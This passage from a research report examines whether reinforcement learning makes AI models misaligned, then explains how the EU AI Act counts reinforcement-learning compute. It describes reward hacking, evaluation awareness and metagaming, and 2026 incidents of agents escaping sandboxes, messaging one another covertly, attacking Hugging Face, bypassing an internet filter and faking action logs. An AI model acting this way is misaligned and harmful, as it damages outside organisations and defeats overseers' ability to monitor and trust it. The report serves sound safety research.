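In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Reinforcement learning on the coding tasks then made the model favour that kind of reasoning about ethical questions, even though the tasks never mentioned such questions. Without the documents, the same training had no such effect. The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's wider behaviour therefore depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded act. Jose and Stastny suspect that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and their documents contained far less text than the model's pretraining data.

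### The same training on different models

Eshuijs and colleagues compared 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained the same way. The models advised simulated users, and a separate model predicted how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted reassurance about something harmful. For example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The other users were more cautious. A chat model could please the first group by encouraging them, but it could also earn high rewards safely, for instance by using a warmer tone.

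Eshuijs and colleagues mainly measured how much more harmful encouragement a model gave to the susceptible users than to the cautious ones. They correlated this difference with model size, where +1 means that larger models always did worse and −1 that they always did better. The correlation was −0.84 when the model acted as a life coach for people with personal problems, +0.81 when it acted as a general assistant giving advice, and +0.72 when it discussed politics with people who had strong views. In further experiments, the researchers traced the reversal to details of the tasks, such as whether the prompt gave the model a therapist's role and whether the model had to infer a user's weakness from the way they wrote.

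Every model trained for 300 steps, with two conversations per step and five replies to each conversation. If the replies were about equally long, the largest model used 28 times as much reinforcement-learning compute as the smallest. More compute therefore went with less exploitation in one setting and more in two others. Larger models are also more capable and often had different earlier training, so these results don't isolate the effect of compute, but they do show that the direction of the relationship can change with the task.

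Most of the standard safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked did not predict which models would become misaligned. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Models that scored better on this test before training exploited users less in the general-advice setting, with a correlation of −0.87.

Experiments with models that process both images and text suggest that the reward is a separate influence on reward hacking. According to *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and a better-designed reward each reduced hacking, and combining them reduced it further. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with the better reward still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

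### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young's maze agents allow much tighter control than language models do. They first trained agents in one or two stages of exactly 3 million steps each, and found that early preferences survive later training. They then expanded the collection to 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze, and looked for a rule that would predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone.

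Their rule gives each feature of an object, such as its colour or shape, a value that rises when training rewards the agent for reaching objects with that feature. If a training stage continues until the agent has fully learned its target, the effect on the value of any other object is approximately

change in value = (ceiling − target's value before training) × similarity to the target

Suppose the ceiling on an object's value is 4, the target's value starts at 0, and another object has a similarity to the target of 0.5. Training that raises the target's value to the ceiling also raises the other object's value by 2, although the agent never earned a reward for reaching that object. Repeating the training adds nothing, because the target's value is already at the ceiling. On this account, a goal spreads to similar things while the agent is learning it, but further practice doesn't spread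 it more.

The rule predicted agents' preferences after two stages of training even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents with one stage. A version that considered only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full rule, which suggests that order has a fairly small effect. Each agent was trained from a single random seed. All stages had the same length, so the experiment varied what the agents learned but not how much training they had. The agents also had no pretraining from which to learn associations like the one between cheating and bad character.

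### What changed in o3 during training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published evidence on a much larger model, o3. They gave alignment tests to successive versions of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was aimed at capability and came before any safety training. They counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be taking such a test. This evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the training included no alignment tests.

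Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the same run further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or supervision that lies outside the situation described in the task. This broader kind of reasoning increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also grew on one test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

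The model's actions changed much less. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and then gives a copy to a safety board, which will refuse to upgrade it if the answers seem too power-seeking. How often the model falsified the copy went up and down during training but ended close to where it started. The researchers also gave the model some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests and found no broad misalignment. But successful reward hacking was very rare in this part of the training, so we can't tell from this run what would have happened if o3 had often been rewarded for cheating.

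The o3 study measured one model repeatedly on unfamiliar tasks but had no comparison copy, so it can't show whether the same compute spent on other training would also have increased evaluation awareness. OpenAI has seen metagaming increase during more recent reinforcement-learning runs too, which makes coincidence less likely. Even without a change in behaviour, the rise in evaluation awareness makes the results of alignment tests harder to trust.

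A simpler experiment comes closer to measuring whether the model pursues reward itself. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model receives an instruction and a hint that a different answer, an odd number, would earn a higher reward. A version of o3 from late in capability training followed the hint more often than an early version did, across several wordings of the instruction. The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. The released o3 followed it less often than the late version, which suggests that later training reduced or hid the tendency.

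Later training had mixed effects on the alignment tests too. On a test that pressures the model to falsify a log of measurements, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples at the end of the capability training to 0.7% in the released model. In another test, the model learns that a high score will stop its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Misaligned actions on that test rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

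Since OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to make its reasoning models safer, part of the improvement on the log test probably came from reinforcement learning. Metagaming on that test also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%, but OpenAI's researchers can't yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

### Cheating by finished models

In June 2025, METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* described models that exploited faults in the scoring of its tasks. A year later, models were cheating often enough to interfere with the measurement of their ability. METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The first estimate is uncertain, with a range from 5 to 40 hours. The model cheated at a higher rate than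 any other publicly available model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The change between these reports, a year apart, may not be due only to more reinforcement learning, because GPT-5.6 Sol also differs from the 2025 models in its pretraining, its general ability and the tasks METR gave it. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. To tell how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained on the same tasks with better graders.

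One difficulty is deciding what a model's cheating shows about its propensities. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models didn't always admit to the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute thinks that in some cases a model may have misunderstood the rules. Evaluators have also found that some models try to hide misbehaviour from the people overseeing them.

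A good result on an alignment test is also weak evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which standard evaluations failed to distinguish ordinary production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A study that finds no effect of reinforcement learning may therefore have used tests too weak to detect one.

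### Misalignment from supervised training

Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model can become broadly misaligned without any reward. They fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Jose and Stastny list later studies that found similar effects after fine-tuning on demonstrations of reward hacking and on unusual aesthetic preferences. In GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5, supervised fine-tuning on bad examples produced broad misalignment, although learning to cheat through reinforcement learning had produced almost none.

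Imitation could plausibly do more damage per example than reinforcement learning. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, known as on-policy, the model learns only from its own attempts, so it is seldom rewarded for harmful replies that safety training has made very rare. Supervised fine-tuning, which works by imitation, can make a model more likely to produce text that it would never have written by itself. Eshuijs and colleagues found that on-policy training preserved some of the protection from safety training, while training on outputs the model had not generated bypassed it.

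The protection isn't complete. In the life-coach setting used by Eshuijs and colleagues, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters resisted for the first half of training, then became sharply more exploitative and finished worse than two smaller models from the same family. They suggest that its safety training worked at first, and that once it stopped working, the model's greater ability made it more effective at exploiting users.

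In reinforcement learning, an error in the grader can also teach a model to cheat without anyone supplying an example of cheating. Supervised fine-tuning mostly lacks this danger because developers choose or generate the examples and can inspect them.

In practice, the bad examples may come from another model's reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a mathematical puzzle task that let them check both whether a program passed its tests and whether its answer was correct. They fine-tuned models on solutions written by other models and left some cheating solutions in the data. The models learned to cheat even when these made up only 1% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the puzzles.

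Here, supervised training introduced the behaviour and reinforcement learning amplified it. A model whose reinforcement-learning share is low because it was trained on another model's outputs may therefore have acquired that model's bad behaviour too.

None of this settles whether the same amount of compute is riskier when used for reinforcement learning than for supervised training. To find out, researchers could let one copy of a model learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, fine-tune a second copy on the same successful cheats with equal compute, and give both the same alignment tests. Khalifa and Khan studied the stages in sequence, which shows how they combine but not which contributes more to misalignment.

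### Whether more compute brings more misalignment

None of these experiments provides a dose-response curve, which would show how much misalignment results from each amount of reinforcement-learning compute when the base model, tasks and grader are held constant. A few do compare shorter and longer training.

The most direct comparison is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). After 400 steps, models trained on easier coding problems had cheated less than others. To test whether these models just needed more time to learn, the researchers doubled the training to 800 steps. The rate of cheating and the quality of the work stayed nearly the same, so roughly doubling the compute had no detectable effect, although the difficulty of the problems clearly did. This agrees with the selection argument, since honest work earns more reward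 on easy problems. But the experiment measured only cheating on coding problems, not misbehaviour elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny found a similar plateau in broader misalignment. In the models first trained on the documents, misalignment rose while the models were learning to cheat and then stayed flat until the end of training. Once every attempt in a group cheats successfully, the rewards are all equal and the model learns almost nothing more, although training continues to use compute.

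The early steps can matter a great deal, even though they take little compute. Jose and Stastny's 24 steps, with four problems each, would produce 1,536 rollouts if the model attempted each problem 16 times. At 5,000 tokens per rollout, generating and training on them would take about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The number and length of attempts are assumptions, but the total would still be tiny if they were ten times too low. The training on documents took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 40 times as much, and made matters worse. The inoculation prompt prevented the spread with almost no extra compute.

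In OpenAI's run, the trend depended on which behavior was measured. Evaluation awareness rose tenfold, while falsification of the survey showed no net change over the same stretch of training. A regulator who wanted to give each reinforcement-learning FLOP a weight for misalignment would get a large number from the first result and zero from the second.

The plateaus don't prove that large runs are safe, because they come from small sets of tasks with a few known cheats, which a model can exhaust quickly. A company that keeps adding tasks gives its model new shortcuts to find, and a more capable model can find shortcuts that an earlier version missed. Misalignment might then rise in steps as training continues, or fall as the company repairs its graders. The experiments also provide very little evidence about task length, which is one of the main sources of danger according to the theory.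 None of them compared how copies of one language model behaved on other tasks after training on short and long versions of the same tasks.

Such an experiment would be feasible on a model of moderate size. Suppose researchers used three amounts of training (the amount Jose and Stastny used, ten times as much and a hundred times as much), two task lengths and two graders, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 60 runs. Even if the long tasks took 50 times as much compute as the short ones, the whole experiment would need about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.4% of the EU threshold. It would not show whether a frontier model would follow the same curve.

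## What the 2026 agent incidents and training pauses show about reinforcement learning

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that reinforcement learning had rewarded similar behaviour in the main model involved. This is the most direct evidence from a frontier model that reinforcement learning can add to loss-of-control risk. But poorly isolated test environments and missing safeguards also contributed to the incident, and nobody has published a test of the same model without that training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning over the summer, and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November. Both companies had reasons besides a view about which training stage causes misalignment.

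### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They gained control of parts of the company's systems and copied some private data.

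About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to read them, and concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check that they had used the specified weakness, and many tasks could not be solved that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed without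 attacking anyone.

Many of the agents studied the scorer after concluding that their task was impossible. This suggests that they were pursuing a passing score, since an agent aiming only to complete the task would have had little reason to do so. But some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group, which doesn't fit a model that seeks only its own reward. OpenAI found that agents also took on goals from one another's messages, and that some refused to take part.

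### Habits that training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training using chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It found that in one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a hole in the testing interface, copied the original and earned a reward. In another task, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice website, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of its virtual machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

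Probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that training then reinforced the behaviour, which "may have contributed" to what the model did on ExploitGym. Agents also learned during training to pass messages through shared systems without permission. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training in which agents benefited from collaborating through an official tool.

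These findings agree with the selection argument, but they come from a single run, with no copy of the model for comparison. A model that becomes more skilled will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. The steady rate of unauthorised messages, with more serious cases among them, could mean that training strengthened a bad habit or made the model better at acting on one it already had.

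METR found that at least 20% of the agents considered tampering with the record of their actions to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small-scale as far as METR could tell. The agents discussed these plans in their written reasoning and made no apparent effort to hide them. METR suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught them not to worry about what they wrote there, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning. But they could also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

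### Ability, isolation and missing safeguards

The attack also took a great deal of ability, because the agents had to find and combine previously unknown flaws in several pieces of software. A weaker model with the same tendencies might never have left its test environment. We can't tell from this how much pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed, because both add to ability.

Agents mostly used their message board to discuss the hardest tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both findings fit the theory of reward hacking, which predicts the most trouble on long tasks where honest work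 rarely succeeds.

Faulty isolation is hard to separate from training, because a model can learn to use gaps in its training environment's isolation and carry that habit into its next environment. When the research model went through reinforcement learning, agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared service. Some training tasks needed online files that the agents had no permitted way to get. Whenever an unauthorised route led to a correct answer, training would have rewarded the agent for taking it.

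OpenAI acknowledges that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that a model can solve every task in the intended way. This is one way more reinforcement learning could increase risk, because a larger collection of tasks will contain more broken ones unless quality control improves as fast as the collection grows.

The missing safeguards also mattered a great deal. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could lower that rate more than a hundredfold without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning could still have been important, because the attack had several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

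OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An internal team had already noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and on 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

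### What investigators could not establish

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had blocked access to the research model, so METR could not question it, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report. METR also had to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR warns that this may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. It has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

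GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest comparison to the research model. It was run on the same test and is about the same size, but far fewer of the agents involved ran on it. If OpenAI had started equal numbers of agents on each model, the research model's agents would have taken part about 19 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But METR doesn't report how many agents ran on each model, only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands across several models. Even a large difference in rates would be hard to attribute to reinforcement learning unless the two models shared a base model and most of their other training.

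A fair test would need copies of the research model trained with and without the leaks. Evaluators would also have to give every copy an easy way out of a simulated test environment. Otherwise, a weaker copy might stay inside only because it lacked the skill to escape. The test OpenAI built after the attack could be a starting point.

OpenAI says that post-training is "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". It said this about a third internal model, which took control of an OpenAI system on 19 July using access left behind by earlier agents. That model was from the same family as Astra, the flagship OpenAI was preparing to release, but had different post-training. OpenAI may well be right, but the claim also helped it distance its next product from the incident.

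### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September training run

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), adds that a harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

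The misconfiguration was a failure of isolation, and the break-ins required considerable ability, but they need not have involved a harmful tendency learned in training. A model told to attack a target in a test may be following its instructions if it mistakes a real company's system for part of the exercise. Without a record of how these models behaved during training, the breaches are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

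eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta has disclosed a similar incident and concludes that the risk extends across the industry. That seems fair as a judgement about risk, but it doesn't identify the cause. Companies that train and test their models in similar ways will tend to have similar accidents, whichever of their shared practices is at fault.

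During training at OpenAI in September, an agent got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This was presumably a reinforcement-learning run, since the agent was taking actions. If the chatbot's help had led to a correct answer, training could have rewarded the agent for bypassing the filter.

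This makes the event a good example of how such a habit could begin, but it doesn't show that earlier training caused it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error, which suggests that it took less skill than the July attack. The escape came after OpenAI spent the summer strengthening its research environments, so it also shows how hard it is to close every security gap.

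### Why the summer pauses stopped reinforcement learning

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

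The two-week pause is mostly evidence of concern about containment. If the training environment has a security flaw, every rollout is another chance for the model to find it. A company would therefore have reason to stop reinforcement learning after an escape even if it believed the training had no effect on the model's propensities. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it had also paused some uses of its models that involved no training but let them run code in research clusters.

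OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run is better evidence that it saw a risk in the training itself. If it had been concerned only about containment, it could have restarted the run as soon as the environment was secure. Instead, it waited for evidence of alignment from smaller runs, treating the large run as something that might make the model behave worse.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the slowdown by recalling a promise to act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign of misalignment in Astra. His words fit equally well with Astra becoming too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk.

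Axios also reported that on 14 August Anthropic had judged that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. It chose which environments to pause by their danger rather than by their compute use, which fits the laboratory evidence.

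OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models where they had access to tools. This again suggests that the immediate danger comes from models that can act, whether or not they are learning at the time.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the same date Press Trust of India gives for the escape. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which doesn't fit this sequence and may be a misprint.

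Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and reached the internet. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier-model training.

### Why Anthropic delayed pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. An Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes the decision as proactive.

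The risk of weight theft gives Anthropic a reason to delay pretraining regardless of how the next model would behave. Pretraining produces a valuable base model, which a thief could train further however they wanted. Delaying pretraining also delays every later stage, including reinforcement learning, so Anthropic could have chosen to do it even if it expected most misalignment to arise in those later stages.

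The rest of Anthropic's programme covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning environments, and has moved staff from the teams for both stages to safety work. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can examine it and whether they are willing to hold it back. These factors apply to both stages.

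Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule, won't see pretraining begin, and can't judge when the company has met its own standard. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but still holds that outsiders can't confirm the dates.

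The objection is sound as far as public evidence goes. Much the same objection applies to OpenAI's pauses, since the public has to rely on the company's account of when training stopped and what the company changed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

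Outside evaluators with enough access to training records could confirm when a run stopped and restarted. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. Even they would find it harder to establish why a company had paused. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus described Anthropic's delay as protection against theft, and the November announcement added alignment as a second purpose. If theft was the main concern, the delay is weak evidence that Anthropic sees pretraining as a source of misalignment.

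Different circumstances also partly explain why OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in summer and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November. OpenAI had to respond to agents escaping from environments that it also used for training, so it stopped the stage in which agents act. Anthropic was preparing to start a new model, so pretraining was the next stage it could delay. OpenAI's plan after the July attack includes more safety material in pretraining and stricter filtering of synthetic data, as well as better rewards and graders in reinforcement learning. Neither company published a comparison of how much each stage contributed to the risk.

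## How the EU AI Act and US state laws count reinforcement-learning compute

The EU AI Act counts reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold at the same rate as pretraining. The European Commission's guidance appears to include both rollouts and weight updates, but it leaves out some supporting work, such as training the models that grade the rollouts. These details can affect how the Act treats a model near the threshold, a company that further trains another company's model, or a model that learned from another model's outputs. They make no difference to the largest models, because pretraining alone takes them past the threshold. California's law explicitly mentions reinforcement learning but gives developers much less guidance on what to count.

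### The EU threshold

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

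The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold. It can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. In its answers to questions about the Act, the Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

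Article 51 doesn't define what cumulative compute includes. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes compute used for all activities and methods intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning isn't among these examples, but the list is open-ended. Recital 97, quoted by the think tank Open Future (2025), lists reinforcement learning among the usual ways of training general-purpose models, so there is little room to argue that it falls outside the total.

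The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on counting compute. Their general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

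### Counting one reinforcement-learning run

The annex does not go through a reinforcement-learning run specifically, so the following result comes from applying its rules and exclusions to the parts of a run.

| Part of the work | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes | Compute that directly contributes to weight updates always counts |
| Writing rollouts that the model trains on | Apparently yes | Generating non-public training data counts |
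| Writing rollouts that the developer discards | Apparently yes | Discarded samples count too |
| Running a grader model on the rollouts | Unsettled | The annex mentions only the training of such models |
| Training a reward model or value function | No | Express exclusion for auxiliary models |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | Express exclusion for parent models |
| Teacher's writing of non-public training text | Yes | Generating non-public training data counts |
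| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |

The argument for counting rollouts is based on how the Commission treats synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 included, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Like synthetic data, a rollout is text that a model writes and then learns from, and developers rarely publish it. Even if rollouts are considered a step in the training algorithm rather than a data set, the general rule would probably still include them, since the model could not have learned without them.

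Generating rollouts can take up a large part of reinforcement-learning compute. It takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and about 6 to train on it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains on every rollout, and for 8 of every 14 FLOP, or 57%, if the developer trains on only one in four.

It is less clear how to treat a run that fails. If training collapses after 1,000 steps and the developer starts again from the original weights, the exclusion for failed experiments seems to apply, because the final model learned nothing from the abandoned run. But if the developer saved some of the rollouts and trained the final model on them, the compute used to generate those rollouts would count.

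A value function is a model that predicts how much reward an unfinished rollout will earn. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms train one alongside the main model, while Group Relative Policy Optimization instead uses the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt. The compute for training a value function doesn't count, so two developers who use the same amount of compute could report different totals if they chose different algorithms.

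The annex excludes the compute used to train reward models but does not address the compute used to run them. The better reading is that running a reward model counts under the general rule, because its judgments determine every weight update and so contribute to the trained model's capabilities. The case for counting is clearer if the reward model also writes corrections that become training text. A provider might instead infer from the exclusion that the Commission regards the reward model as separate and wants to leave out all its compute. The amount of compute involved is often modest, unless the reward model is much larger than the model being trained.

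Recital 111 refers to compute used before deployment, but the Commission treats a provider's development of a model after release as part of the same model's life, and tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout. A company that updates its released model every month with more reinforcement learning should therefore expect the compute from each update to be added to the model's total.

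The exclusions leave out a good deal of a company's work, since final training runs take only a minority of its spending on research and development compute. Some of the rest, such as generating private synthetic data, still counts, but exploratory research and failed experiments do not. One practical reason is that a company would struggle to decide which model a failed experiment's compute should count toward.

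### Estimating the total

The Commission offers two methods of estimation. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and their utilisation:

compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

This works for reinforcement learning if the provider measures utilisation separately for that stage. For example, applying DeepSeek-V3's pretraining utilisation to R1-Zero's chip-hours would overstate R1-Zero's compute more than tenfold.

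The second method counts operations from the model's architecture. For some large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission gives the usual pretraining formula, 6 × total parameters × training tokens. For a mixture of experts, the formula works only with active parameters, the ones used for each token. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is a third of the threshold when calculated with active parameters, but six times the threshold (6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP) when calculated with total parameters.

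Even with the right parameter count, the formula undercounts the compute used for rollouts. It includes the 6 FLOP per parameter for training on a token but not the 2 for generating it, and it omits discarded rollouts because the model never trains on them. If a developer keeps one rollout in four, the formula would capture only 43% of the compute used to generate and train on rollouts.

Long rollouts also require a lot of compute for attention, which the formula leaves out. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that this compute is negligible if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, a condition that any large language model meets. The footnote appears to misstate the condition, because the Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which Kaplan and colleagues apply it to the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token).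 DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168. For a rollout of 120,000 tokens, about the length of Xiaomi's, a twelfth of the context is 10,000, which exceeds that width, so the compute for attention is far from negligible.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. If its pretraining estimate were exact, a provider could omit a reinforcement-learning stage that took up to 23% of the true total and still be within the margin. But the margin is meant for uncertainty, and a provider that knowingly leaves out compute that counts can hardly call the result its best judgment.

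As reinforcement learning's share of compute grows, the error from leaving out the compute used to generate rollouts eventually exceeds the 30% margin. For the developer who keeps one rollout in four, this would happen once reinforcement learning made up about 40% of the true total.

### When equal counting changes the result

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some training techniques add more capability than others for the same amount of compute, and gives reasoning training as the most relevant example. Counting all training compute equally ignores this difference. But the Act uses the compute total only to determine whether a model is above or below a threshold, so the difference affects a model's legal status only when its total is near one.

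A model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is at 20 times the threshold before reinforcement learning starts, so the law would impose the same duties on it whether reinforcement-learning compute counted for nothing or a hundredfold. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning is just below the threshold, and would cross it if each reinforcement-learning FLOP counted more than double.

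Counting reinforcement-learning compute matters a great deal for some models. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably passed the EU threshold only because of the training Cursor added to Moonshot's base model. A rule that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler once recommended, could have excluded Composer 2.5, depending on how much of Cursor's further training counted as pretraining. Counting reinforcement-learning and pretraining compute equally therefore works reasonably well when the reinforcement-learning stage is very large, but it is least informative when a small stage has a large effect.

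### Training another company's model further

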